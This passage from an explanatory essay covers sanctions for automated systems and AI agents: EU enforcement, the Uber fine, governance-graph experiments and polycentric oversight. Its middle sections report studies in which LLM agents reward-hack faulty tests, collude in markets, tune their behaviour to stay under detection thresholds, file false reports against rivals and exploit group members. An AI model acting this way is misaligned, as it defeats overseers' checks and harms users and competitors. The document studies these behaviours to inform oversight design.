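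It can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate daily until the company obeys an order or keeps its commitments. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover. If the vendor with a €10 million turnover came under the AI Office, that would be about €1,370 a day, or €41,000 a month. Because the authority already knows about the violation, p is effectively 1, so the monthly total slightly exceeds the €40,000 that the vendor saves. A daily penalty can therefore stop a known violation even if it totals far less than the fine needed to deter one that might go undetected.

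The housing office might not face fines at all, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies. The remaining sanction might then be an order to correct the system or stop using it.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 the software temporarily deactivated drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while deactivated. The authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement, in breach of the GDPR, and had not told drivers enough about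 them.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020, when the French data protection authority received a complaint from 171 French drivers through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The organisation extended the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it consulted its French counterpart.

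Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) includes a company statement that the policies were "discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. By October 2026, no court had given a final ruling.

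The fine is based on Uber's turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion, which makes the legal maximum about €1.78 billion and the fine 1.85% of turnover. The deterrence condition would instead start from the amount Uber saved by not having people review the decisions, but that amount is not public.

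Uber may have saved little by not reviewing deactivations for low ratings. Even at €100 per review, checking all 126 would have cost €12,600, so a fine of €12.6 million would cancel the saving if the chance of detection were one in a thousand. This gives some support to Uber's complaint about proportion. But the calculation leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and the company's saving is a poor measure of the harm to a driver who loses an income.

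The delay is harder to defend. The fine came six years after the complaint and about four years after the conduct ended, too late to protect any of the drivers who complained. Delay also makes a fine less of a deterrent. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year treats a €400,000 fine six years away like one of about €252,000 today. To deter as much as an immediate €400,000 fine, the delayed fine would have to be about €635,000.

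The earlier fines from the same complaint were for different violations. The authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU, so the second fine was not an escalation of the first. Both also came after the automated deactivations had ended, so neither could have served as a warning to stop them.

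The GDPR did have intermediate steps. The authority could have ordered Uber to have a person review each deactivation, or temporarily banned the fully automated ones. Neither CNIL nor the European Data Protection Board mentions any such interim order. The complaint itself may have persuaded Uber to change its policies, which would mean an early informal step worked. But an order in 2020 or 2021 would have helped a driver without an income much more than a large fine in 2026. The fine does not compensate drivers, and Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

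### Harm that cannot wait

The power to suspend a system immediately matters most when the harm is irreversible. A larger fine for the next mistake doesn't help a tenant who has lost her home because the system wrongly stopped her benefit, so the authority has to be able to suspend the system before proving a violation.

An authority can justify pausing a program on much weaker evidence than it would need for a fine. Suppose a pause costs €2,000 a day in staff time and delays, while the program does €20,000 of harm a day if the authority's suspicion is correct. The pause is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 10% chance of being correct, since 0.1 × €20,000 = €2,000, but a 10% chance of guilt is too low to justify a heavy fine.

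Stopping the whole system may hurt the people the authority wants to protect. Tenants still need their benefit while the program is off, and banning Uber's app would have taken work away from every driver. A narrower order can avoid much of this harm. The housing office could let the program keep approving applications but require a person to decide every refusal. At eight minutes each, the usual 48 refusals a day would take 6.4 hours, about one employee's working day, compared with 64 hours for all 480 decisions. A person would also have to decide any cuts to existing payments, which would add to the work, and the reviewers would need the original records.

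Some organisations treat fines as an ordinary business cost. A continuing violation of New York's hiring law costs at most about $45,600 a month. An employer that saved $40,000 a month by ignoring the law would profit unless it had at least an 88% chance of eventually paying the full penalty for every day of the violation. One answer is to raise the fine. Another is to escalate to a non-monetary sanction, such as an order to stop using the software, which an employer cannot simply add to its budget.

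### The system, the operator or the provider

An automated system cannot be fined or deterred, so sanctioning it can only mean restricting it or switching it off. A fine has to fall on an organisation, and it deters only if that organisation controls the conduct and gains from it. If a housing office saves money by skipping human checks, fining the vendor will not change that. If the vendor sold the same faulty program to thirty cities, fining each city's housing office would be a slow way to get the vendor to fix it. An authority can address an order under Article 79 of the AI Act to either the provider or the organisation using the system, because the Act's term "operator" covers both.

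The effect of graduated sanctions also depends on whether an authority records past violations against the program or the vendor. If it records them against the program, a vendor can release a new version under another name and start again with a warning. Recording them only against the vendor may extend a ban to products that have nothing wrong with them. An authority can avoid both problems by restricting the faulty version and counting the violation against the organisation responsible for it.

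### Appeals and a return to good standing

Article 99 requires effective judicial remedies and due process for those who face penalties. Companies under the AI Office's supervision can see most of the case file, subject to confidentiality. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

Appeals correct mistakes, but they also reduce the sanction a company expects. Sterling notes that the large fines European authorities impose on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals. If the housing office expected an appeal to halve its fine, the fine would have to rise from €400,000 to €800,000 to deter it equally.

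An appeal that suspends an order to stop is more damaging. If the office could keep skipping checks during a two-year appeal, it would save another €960,000. Under a sensible arrangement, the order would take effect at once, the office would get a quick hearing on whether to lift it, and the fine would not be due until the court had ruled.

An organisation that has corrected its conduct also needs a way back down the sanctions ladder. Otherwise, it has less reason to improve, and a minor new mistake may bring a harsh penalty because of an old one. The simplest rule is to remove one step after a year without findings, but this works only if violations are likely to be detected. An office that kept skipping checks would have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of going unnoticed for the year if the monthly chance of detection were 10%, and about a 0.02% chance if it were 50%.

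Where detection is poor, the office should have to pass an independent audit before it moves down. The public record should change as well. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies by name, but the regulation does not require a later notice that a company has fixed the problem.

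## Sanctions applied by software to AI agents

Some software reacts to penalties, unlike the housing-benefit program, which fines cannot deter. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions. If it checks its past profits before each decision, it may act differently after a penalty reduces them. Such agents can act too fast for a human regulator, so researchers have built enforcement software.

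### Electronic institutions

Computer scientists were studying how software could sanction agents long before today's language models. An electronic institution is a software environment that defines the roles agents can take (buyer or seller, for example), the messages each role may send and when, and the penalties for breaking the rules. It doesn't depend on how an agent works internally, so agents built by different organisations can take part.

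Researchers in this field distinguish regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, from enforcement, which leaves the act possible and punishes it. An auction program that discards late bids uses regimentation, while one that accepts them and charges a fee uses enforcement.

If the rules are written in a logical language, a computer can also check them against each other. King (*Governing Governance*, 2016) built a system that looks for cases where a lower-level rule, such as a national regulation, would breach a higher one, such as a human rights charter, and then suggests the smallest changes that would remove the conflict. The system finds faults in the rules but can't predict whether agents will obey them.

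### Ostrom's principles in a simulation

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote six of Ostrom's eight principles as logical rules, leaving out the right to organise and nested organisation. They then simulated 120 simple agents, of which 100 belonged to an institution and had the right to draw on a shared pool of up to 10,000 units.

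In the hardest setting, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by mistake. If the monitor caught a member, that member could not request resources for 5 time steps after a first offence, 10 after a second and 15 after a third. After that, the institution expelled it. Members could appeal, and they won if the monitor had not reported them in the previous 30 steps.

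The table shows the results as the researchers added principles, with 100 runs in each row. The last column gives the resources that agents obtained as a share of the theoretical maximum.

| Rules in force | Result | Resources obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, allocation rules and voting | Four in five pools ran out before step 140 | 38% |
| The same, plus monitoring and expulsion for a first offence | Few pools ran out, but institutions expelled far more than 50 members | 50% |
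| The same, but with graduated sanctions | No pool ran out, and many more members stayed | 77% |
| The same, plus appeals | Very few pools ran out, and still more members stayed | 79% |

Immediate expulsion did badly because it removed members that had only made a mistake. This supports the argument for starting with low penalties when some findings are wrong.

Monitoring could also use up more units than it saved. Each observation took 50 units, so checking 10% of the members used 500 per step, about as much as ten members would request. When every member was honest, this emptied the pool in all 100 runs before step 150. When half the members took too much, the same level of monitoring more than doubled what agents obtained.

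The simulation by Pitt and colleagues shows what graduated sanctions can achieve if agents respond to them, but it can't show that real agents will. The simulated agents could become more compliant after a sanction because the researchers had programmed them to, and the monitor never misreported anyone. The researchers' conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions is therefore too strong.

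### How the governance graph works

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions on language models, whose reactions nobody had programmed in advance. In a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) put the rules outside the agents because, they argue, training and written instructions may fail once an agent can gain by ignoring them, and agents that behave well alone may still collude when they interact.

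Their governance graph lists the states an agent can be in, such as "active" or "fined", and the permitted moves between them. Enforcement in a simulated market works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system publishes a rules file containing the states, the permitted moves, the penalties and the thresholds.
2. In each round, a detector applies fixed formulas to public market data. It does not use a language model.
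3. If the figures cross a threshold, the detector opens a case that identifies the rule and the evidence.
4. A decision procedure, which is also in the rules file, compares the case with the firm's current state and requests a move, such as from active to warning.
5. An enforcement program checks that the file permits the move and that any waiting period is over, then applies the sanction.
6. The same program adds the case, the move and the version of the rules to a log. It also logs the moves it refuses.

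The rules follow a template that Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. Each rule states who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and the penalty for breaking it, introduced by "or else". For example, each firm must choose its quantities independently, or else it receives a warning. The enforcement program can apply only the penalties in the rules file, so an outsider can check every sanction against the published rules if nobody has altered the log.

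A warning costs a firm nothing. A fine takes 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. The minimum fine is $200, so a firm that earned $400 would pay $200 for a first fine instead of $140. A suspended firm cannot produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can return to good standing once the market has recovered. A firm can also earn a credit for two consecutive clean rounds and use it to lower its fine by one step. It can hold at most three credits, which lose value over time. It gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated. The designers wanted the expected sanction to be at least as large as the gain from collusion, which is the usual condition for deterrence.

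### Two firms and two goods

In the experiment, two firms run by language models sold the same two goods. Each round, each firm decided how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they could collude by each concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival, so that both faced little competition.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six configurations, three with the same model running both firms and three with different models. They ran 90 markets without governance, 90 with a ban on collusion written into the firms' instructions, and 90 with the governance graph.

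The researchers measured how far each firm specialised in one good, and how concentrated the market for each good was. They calculated concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 if two firms share a market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. They compared both measures with the competitive outcome, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. Each run then received a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). One way to reach tier 4 was for concentration to exceed the competitive level by more than 80%.

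| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference on average. It lowered the mean collusion tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Sanctions reduced the mean tier in all six configurations. If sanctions had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time.

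Across its 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It took action in 81 of them, so publishing the penalties in advance did not keep most firms from triggering the detector. The system also imposed more fines than warnings, whereas regulators in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid use the mildest measures most often.

Strong or severe collusion persisted in 22 of the 90 runs. The enforcement program rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. More suspensions might have reduced the remaining collusion, but each would also have removed one of only two competitors from the market.

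### Reasons for caution about the market result

Some of the improvement under sanctions could have come from repeated, specific advice rather than from the fines. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and its rival's. The published examples include advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of clean rounds the firm still needs. Firms under the written ban read a fixed text with no such feedback. The comparison had no group that received the notices without the fines.

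The detector also measured the same two market features, concentration and specialisation, that the researchers used to score collusion. A firm that learned to meet the detector's criteria would therefore tend to get a good score, whether or not customers benefited. For example, a fined firm could get relief only if concentration was 0.65 or less. If each firm held 77% of the market for one good and 23% for the other, concentration would be 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.646, which meets the condition. Yet that is 29% above the 0.5 that an even split would give, and if an even split were the competitive outcome, it would count as at least moderate collusion on the researchers' scale.

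Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds. They also note that their market had only two firms and left out contracts and new competitors. Total profits fell by about 16% under sanctions, which suggests that competition increased, although the fines may account for some of the fall.

Other researchers found a much smaller benefit when they adapted the governance graph for 18 agents that bartered three goods, and gradually added 16 agents that always cheated (Ng and Shen, 2026, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*). Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,288 points with the graph and 1,209 when they could only communicate. They earned 1,556 when they could hand a trade to a mediator, which stopped either side from cheating if both used it. Honest agents earned 685 when agents could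 instead pay to punish each other.

The researchers ran each condition once, so the 7% gain from the governance graph could easily be chance. The mediator's lead is larger and came from regimentation. Honest agents lost nothing by using the mediator, and the system did not have to detect cheating or decide on a penalty.

### Cheating that spreads after rejection

Other agents may copy a violation before anyone deals with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's grading to get a passing result.

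The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

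Cheating has also spread through shared work outside this experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for useful techniques found fraudulent ones.

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That rate is far below the rate after an accepted cheat but still several times the rate among agents working alone.

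One explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated if their instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The record also showed agents how to cheat, even when the label read "rejected".

The "rejected" label was a poor signal of cheating in the experiments that assigned it automatically. They applied it to any code that failed a visible test, and correct code always failed one. An agent could therefore see honest work and cheating under the same label, with nothing to indicate that only the cheating had broken a rule.

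When the record had no labels, a chat warning from an honest agent about the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

### Rejection and a real penalty

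Rejection withholds a reward, whereas a penalty takes away something the agent already has. The difference matters when honest work earns nothing either. Suppose an accepted submission is worth V to an agent, and the reviewer accepts a cheat with probability a. With rejection alone, a cheat is worth a × V on average, which is never less than zero. If each rejected cheat also costs the agent a penalty S, cheating is worth

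a × V − (1 − a) × S

Vaid's reviewer accepted 1 cheat in 172. At that rate, cheating would lose value on average if the penalty for each rejected cheat were more than 1/171, or about 0.6%, of the value of an accepted submission. A very small penalty would therefore deter an agent that wanted acceptance and calculated in this way, although Vaid's agents may have done neither.

The two experiments also differed in what honest behaviour could achieve. A firm in the market could make both goods, still earn a profit and regain good standing, but an honest programming agent could never pass the visible tests. Repairing the faulty test, or rewarding agents that reported it, might therefore reduce cheating more than a penalty would.

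Penalties don't always change an agent's behaviour. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town in which Grok agents could assault and rob one another. In one of their studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Blocking criminal actions before they took effect kept crime at zero in every run. However, the main offender's instructions had prompted its behaviour, and two of the researchers had designed the blocking protocol.

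*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation among the small language models it tested. At several model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more, so the penalties may have discouraged contributing.

The fines in the market experiment had two advantages: they reduced profit, which the firms were instructed to maximise, and the firms read about their penalties before the next decision. If an agent keeps no memory between tasks, a past penalty can't influence it unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that agents write together, therefore treats sanctions on such agents as containment. Slowing an agent down or suspending its privileges limits the damage, and at higher sanction levels the system also alerts the agent's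 operator, who can repair the agent.

Agents can also exploit a penalty system. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers and removed any agent that was reported. Agents trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against competitors, and in two of three simulated environments the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. The system became more robust when it tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. The market experiment avoided this problem by relying on publicly available figures, which do not exist for many kinds of misconduct.

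Whether punishing one agent stops others from copying it remains untested. In the closest experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent "was penalized". Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but the line reported the reversal and the penalty together, did not give the penalty's size and did not threaten the agents that read it. In the market, each firm could see its rival's penalties, but there were only two firms, so a violation could not spread through a wider group.

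A direct test would give Vaid's agents a score to protect. Some groups would only have their cheats rejected, others would also lose points, and others would receive the same notices without losing points. Another group would work from a record with the rejected cheats removed, which Vaid suggests as future research. This test would still leave out the agents' operators. A company whose trading agent kept being fined could change the agent's instructions so that it competed properly, or so that it stayed just below the thresholds. Neither experiment shows which is more likely.

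## Oversight by several independent authorities

The governance graph had a single detector, so a firm could escape detection by keeping its figures just under the thresholds. A second authority looking at different evidence might have caught it. But extra authorities cost money, and each may assume another is dealing with the problem.

### What a second overseer adds

Suppose a data protection authority would find 60% of the serious faults in a city's benefit software, and a public auditor would find 50%. If their misses are unrelated, they would both miss 20% of the faults (0.4 × 0.5) and together find 80%. A second overseer adds much less if both rely on the same evidence. In the housing-benefit scheme, two overseers who relied on the vendor's log would both miss the merged records, so one of them has to start from the tenants' original documents. Overseers can also re-check each other's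 work, as New York's State Comptroller did with the city agency that enforces the hiring law.

Separate authorities can also fit rules to local conditions. In a city where many tenants' names are transliterated from another alphabet, the data supplier may need to compare addresses as well as names, a check that would be wasteful elsewhere. A national regulator might never hear of the problem, while a small city probably can't afford to hire anyone who can read the vendor's code. Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, concluded from decades of commons research that neither local nor higher-level management works well by itself.

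The third benefit is protection against what political scientists call capture, when a regulator comes to serve the organisations it oversees. If a vendor wins over one regulator, others can still act against it, and a tenants' association can take its complaint to them. This only works if the other authorities have powers of their own, so an ombudsman who can only forward complaints to the captured regulator would not help.

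### Many small institutions or one large one

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares local sanctioning institutions with a global one, using a simulation designed with climate agreements in mind. A population of 100 players forms groups of four, and each player can contribute a tenth of an endowment towards a common goal. If fewer than three of the four contribute, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses whatever they have left. Players tend to copy those who are doing better.

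Some players, called punishers, contribute and also pay a tax to an institution that fines non-contributors. The fine is ten times the tax. A local institution needs one punisher in its group of four, and a global one needs 25 in the population of 100, so the required share is a quarter in both cases.

| Risk of disaster (r) | Groups that succeed, global institution | Groups that succeed, local institutions |
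|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

When the risk is high, most groups succeed whatever the institution. When the risk is low, the global institution keeps collapsing. Once nearly everyone contributes, punishers are paying for an institution that has almost nobody to fine, so players who contribute without paying the tax do better. The number of punishers then drifts below 25, fines stop everywhere at once, and free riders take over. With local institutions, some groups still have a punisher when others have none.

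The global institution fails because paying for it is voluntary. A national regulator funded from taxes does not disappear when companies start to comply, although its budget may shrink. The result is more relevant to oversight that an industry funds by choice, where one large body could lose its funding in a year with few violations.

### Two kinds of clinic in the Eastern Cape

The best-known case against this kind of arrangement comes from public health. In *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa*, Lieberman (2011) studied the response to HIV in the Eastern Cape, where national, provincial and municipal governments, foreign donors and charities were all involved. Lieberman interviewed councillors, clinic administrators, charities, traditional leaders and others, and surveyed local councillors.

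In *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?*, a summary of the study, Lieberman describes areas with two types of clinic, one run by the municipality and the other by the province. This duplicated some services, and the two sides quarrelled about money because the provincial clinics generally had more. Municipalities ran programmes on funds from higher levels of government, which made it difficult to hire permanent staff. Charities complained about the time they spent writing reports for donors, including PEPFAR, the United States government's AIDS programme.

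People also looked to the wrong authority. In a 2009 survey, South Africans overwhelmingly held the national government responsible for dealing with HIV, although the provinces had the leading role in health. Fewer than 20% of Eastern Cape residents named donors or civil society as appropriate authorities, even though both played a large role. A patient with a complaint, or a voter who wanted to punish someone, would often have picked a body that had not made the decision.

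Lieberman argues that the usual remedy, telling rival organisations to coordinate, is unlikely to work without strong incentives and enforceable sanctions. The literature review *Governance, coordination, and accountability in public health emergency preparedness and response* cites similar findings from the United States, where unclear roles accompanied breakdowns in coordination after Hurricane Katrina.

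One reply is that evidence from one province cannot show what a single authority would have done better, and Lieberman does not claim to have found the best structure. The number of authorities also can't explain the large differences between provinces that have the same three levels of government. According to *Reconciling the science and policy divide*, 58.5% of health professionals' posts were vacant in Limpopo, a poor rural province, compared with 29.0% in the Western Cape.

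Another reply is that some partnerships worked. *Differences in antiretroviral scale up in three South African provinces* contrasts the Western Cape with the Free State. The Western Cape government built its HIV treatment programme with a handful of outside organisations, while the Free State kept to a fixed model. The Free State divided each patient's care between facilities, and by 2006 patients at some sites waited three months between assessment and treatment. This example partly supports Lieberman, since the delay arose where one facility handed patients to another. *Norm diffusion and health system strengthening* argues that national leadership remained the main reason South Africa's more successful health partnerships succeeded.

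The lesson from South Africa is that somebody has to be in charge of the handovers. A defender of polycentric governance could also reply that the rival clinics were not a polycentric system, because under Vincent Ostrom's definition authorities form a system only if they take each other into account. This reply is weak because it makes polycentric governance successful by definition, and an official about to create a second authority can't know in advance whether the two will cooperate.

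### Who answers for the whole

Even authorities that cooperate can be hard to hold to account. Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, points out that it is difficult to blame one body for how another enforced its rule, or to blame the enforcer for a rule it did not write. Black sets out three possible arrangements, in which one regulator answers for all the regulators, every regulator answers for the whole regime, or each answers only for its own part.

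The last of these is the easiest to set up, but it would fail the tenant who lost 200 euros a month, because each overseer could truthfully report that it had done its own job, just as the four organisations did. Holding every regulator responsible for the whole would be unfair to those with no power over the data supplier. A single lead authority seems the most workable option, provided it can at least demand an answer from the others.

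Black also argues that one form of accountability can't simply replace another, because people want different things from accountability. An audit may satisfy those who care about efficiency, but not tenants who want a hearing or a vote. Some demands conflict, so a regulator may not be able to meet them all. For example, a board of technical experts may satisfy the companies it regulates but alienate everyone else. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to conflicting demands and, in an account that Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy from anyone.

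An authority may have to give up a sanction to get another authority's help. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce those standards. In return, it had to abandon its blacklists of countries that did not comply.

Black's article explains how regulators might respond to such pressures but does not measure how often they do. According to the article, there was little research on how non-governmental regulators handle competing demands.

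### Three kinds of authority in the European Union

The European Union divides oversight of automated decisions by law and by sector. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act, and data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Sector authorities enforce their own sector's rules, and some also enforce the AI Act there. For example, a country's financial supervisor normally acts as the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services.

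In the housing-benefit scheme, the division might look like this:

| Problem | Likely authority |
|---|---|
| The supplier merges two people's records | Data protection authority, because the GDPR requires accurate personal data |
| The vendor's AI system lacks the required logs | Market surveillance authority, once the logging duties apply |
| The payment breaks national benefit rules | The benefit appeals body or a court |
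| One ethnic group receives more wrong letters | National equality body, perhaps with the others |

The overlap between authorities is useful where one law has a gap. If the vendor's program falls outside the AI Act, the data protection authority can still investigate the merged records. The weakness is that a tenant, who sees only a letter with the wrong amount, would have to work out the cause of the error before she knew which authority to approach.

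The AI Act requires some coordination between authorities. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents that the Act requires. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights must inform those bodies and cooperate with them. When setting a fine, an authority considers fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct. These provisions reduce duplicated work, but none of them makes one authority follow a tenant's complaint from the supplier to the appeals contractor.

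Dividing oversight by country creates a different risk, that companies will seek out the most lenient authority. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases, as the Dutch authority did with Uber. A company can therefore influence who investigates it by choosing where to put its European headquarters. As a safeguard, the other authorities concerned can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board can settle the dispute with a binding decision.

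### How large a group can grow before its leader stops caring

Choice has the opposite effect when the people under an authority have it, because the authority may treat them better if they can leave. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out when the threat of leaving is strong enough to have this effect. In its model, each agent can act alone or join a group whose leader, called the centre, decides for the members. Larger groups share costs better, but their centre loses less when one member leaves.

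The model uses six quantities:

- m is the number of agents in the group, including the centre.
- κ (kappa) is the group's fixed cost per round, which all m agents share equally.
- d is what the centre gains per round by exploiting one member, who loses the same amount.
- L is the number of rounds for which members are locked in before they can leave.
- α (alpha) is the probability that an exploited member finds out and then leaves.
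- δ (delta) is the probability, after each round, that the game continues.

Each agent pays κ/m per round. If one member leaves, each of the others pays κ/(m − 1), so the centre's own cost rises by

κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ/(m(m − 1))

When κ = 105, the centre loses 17.5 per round from a departure in a group of three, but only about 1.2 in a group of ten.

A centre that exploits a member for the whole locked-in period can expect to gain d + dδ + … + dδ^(L−1), which equals d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). The member then leaves with probability α, and the centre pays the higher cost for the rest of the game. Its expected loss is αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ÷ (1 − δ). Exploitation doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling 1 − δ and rearranging gives

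m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

Take α = 0.5, κ = 105, δ = 0.9 and d = 5. If members are locked in for one round, the right-hand side is 47.25 ÷ 0.5, or 94.5. A group of 10 satisfies the condition, since 10 × 9 = 90, but a group of 11 does not, since 11 × 10 = 110. If members are locked in for three rounds, δ^L falls to 0.729 and the right-hand side to about 28.2. The largest accountable group then has 5 members, because 5 × 4 = 20 and 6 × 5 = 30. The longer lock-in gives the centre more time to exploit a member and delays the punishment.

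Groups can also be too small. A member loses ℓ per round by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile only if the saving, κ − κ/m, is at least ℓ. If ℓ = 70, a group needs at least three agents. With the three-round lock-in, 30 agents who all want to belong to an accountable group must therefore form between 6 and 10 groups. A single group of 30 would save the most, but its centre would have almost nothing to fear from any one member.

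The limit applies only to the threat of one member leaving. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal sanctions, reputation or a joint departure could keep the centre of a larger group honest. The calculation also assumes that nobody replaces the member who leaves, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Thirty agents who could leave

The researchers then ran ten games, each with 30 agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Five games began with one centre in charge of all the agents and five with independent agents. Each game lasted 20 periods of five rounds, and agents could change groups between periods. Exploited members always found out and had to leave at the end of the period, so α was 1. With the chosen costs, an accountable group had three to seven agents. The researchers called a period polycentric if it had at least two groups of that size.

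| | One centre at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Members' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the members would collectively have been better off alone. Groups grew, in some cases to 14 agents, then lost exploited members and formed again, rather than settling at an accountable size.

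Exploitation was common even though every victim left, because victims often came back. Before each later choice of group, a victim who was still barred had a 50% chance of being allowed to rejoin, and other agents could take the empty place in the meantime. Members could not see how a centre had treated anyone else, so newcomers had no warning. The simulation tests exit under poor conditions, and a public history of each centre's conduct might have changed the result.

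To test whether the choice of model mattered, the researchers presented the same decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, without letting its answers affect the games. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead, Sol in 99.2% of 4,551 cases and Luna in 96.5%. But in 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol began to exploit at least one more member in 41.8% of cases and Luna in 31.8%. In groups of three to seven, Sol did so in 31.5% of cases and Luna in 20.8%, compared with 44.0% and 28.0% in larger groups. Both models exploited more in groups above the limit, as the theory suggests, but they also exploited often in groups below it.

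In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna's written explanations focused on the higher costs that follow a departure, while Sol's mostly predicted that the group would keep or replace its members. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but they do show what the threat of departure depends on, since a centre that expects departing members to be replaced has little reason to fear losing them.

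Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that centres running on the same model may make the same mistakes. If so, two AI auditors built on one model would be a poor substitute for the two overseers whose misses are unrelated.

### Licensed private overseers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Governments often lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, and industry bodies that write technical standards do not answer to the public. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. These regulators could inspect their clients' systems, impose requirements and collect fines.

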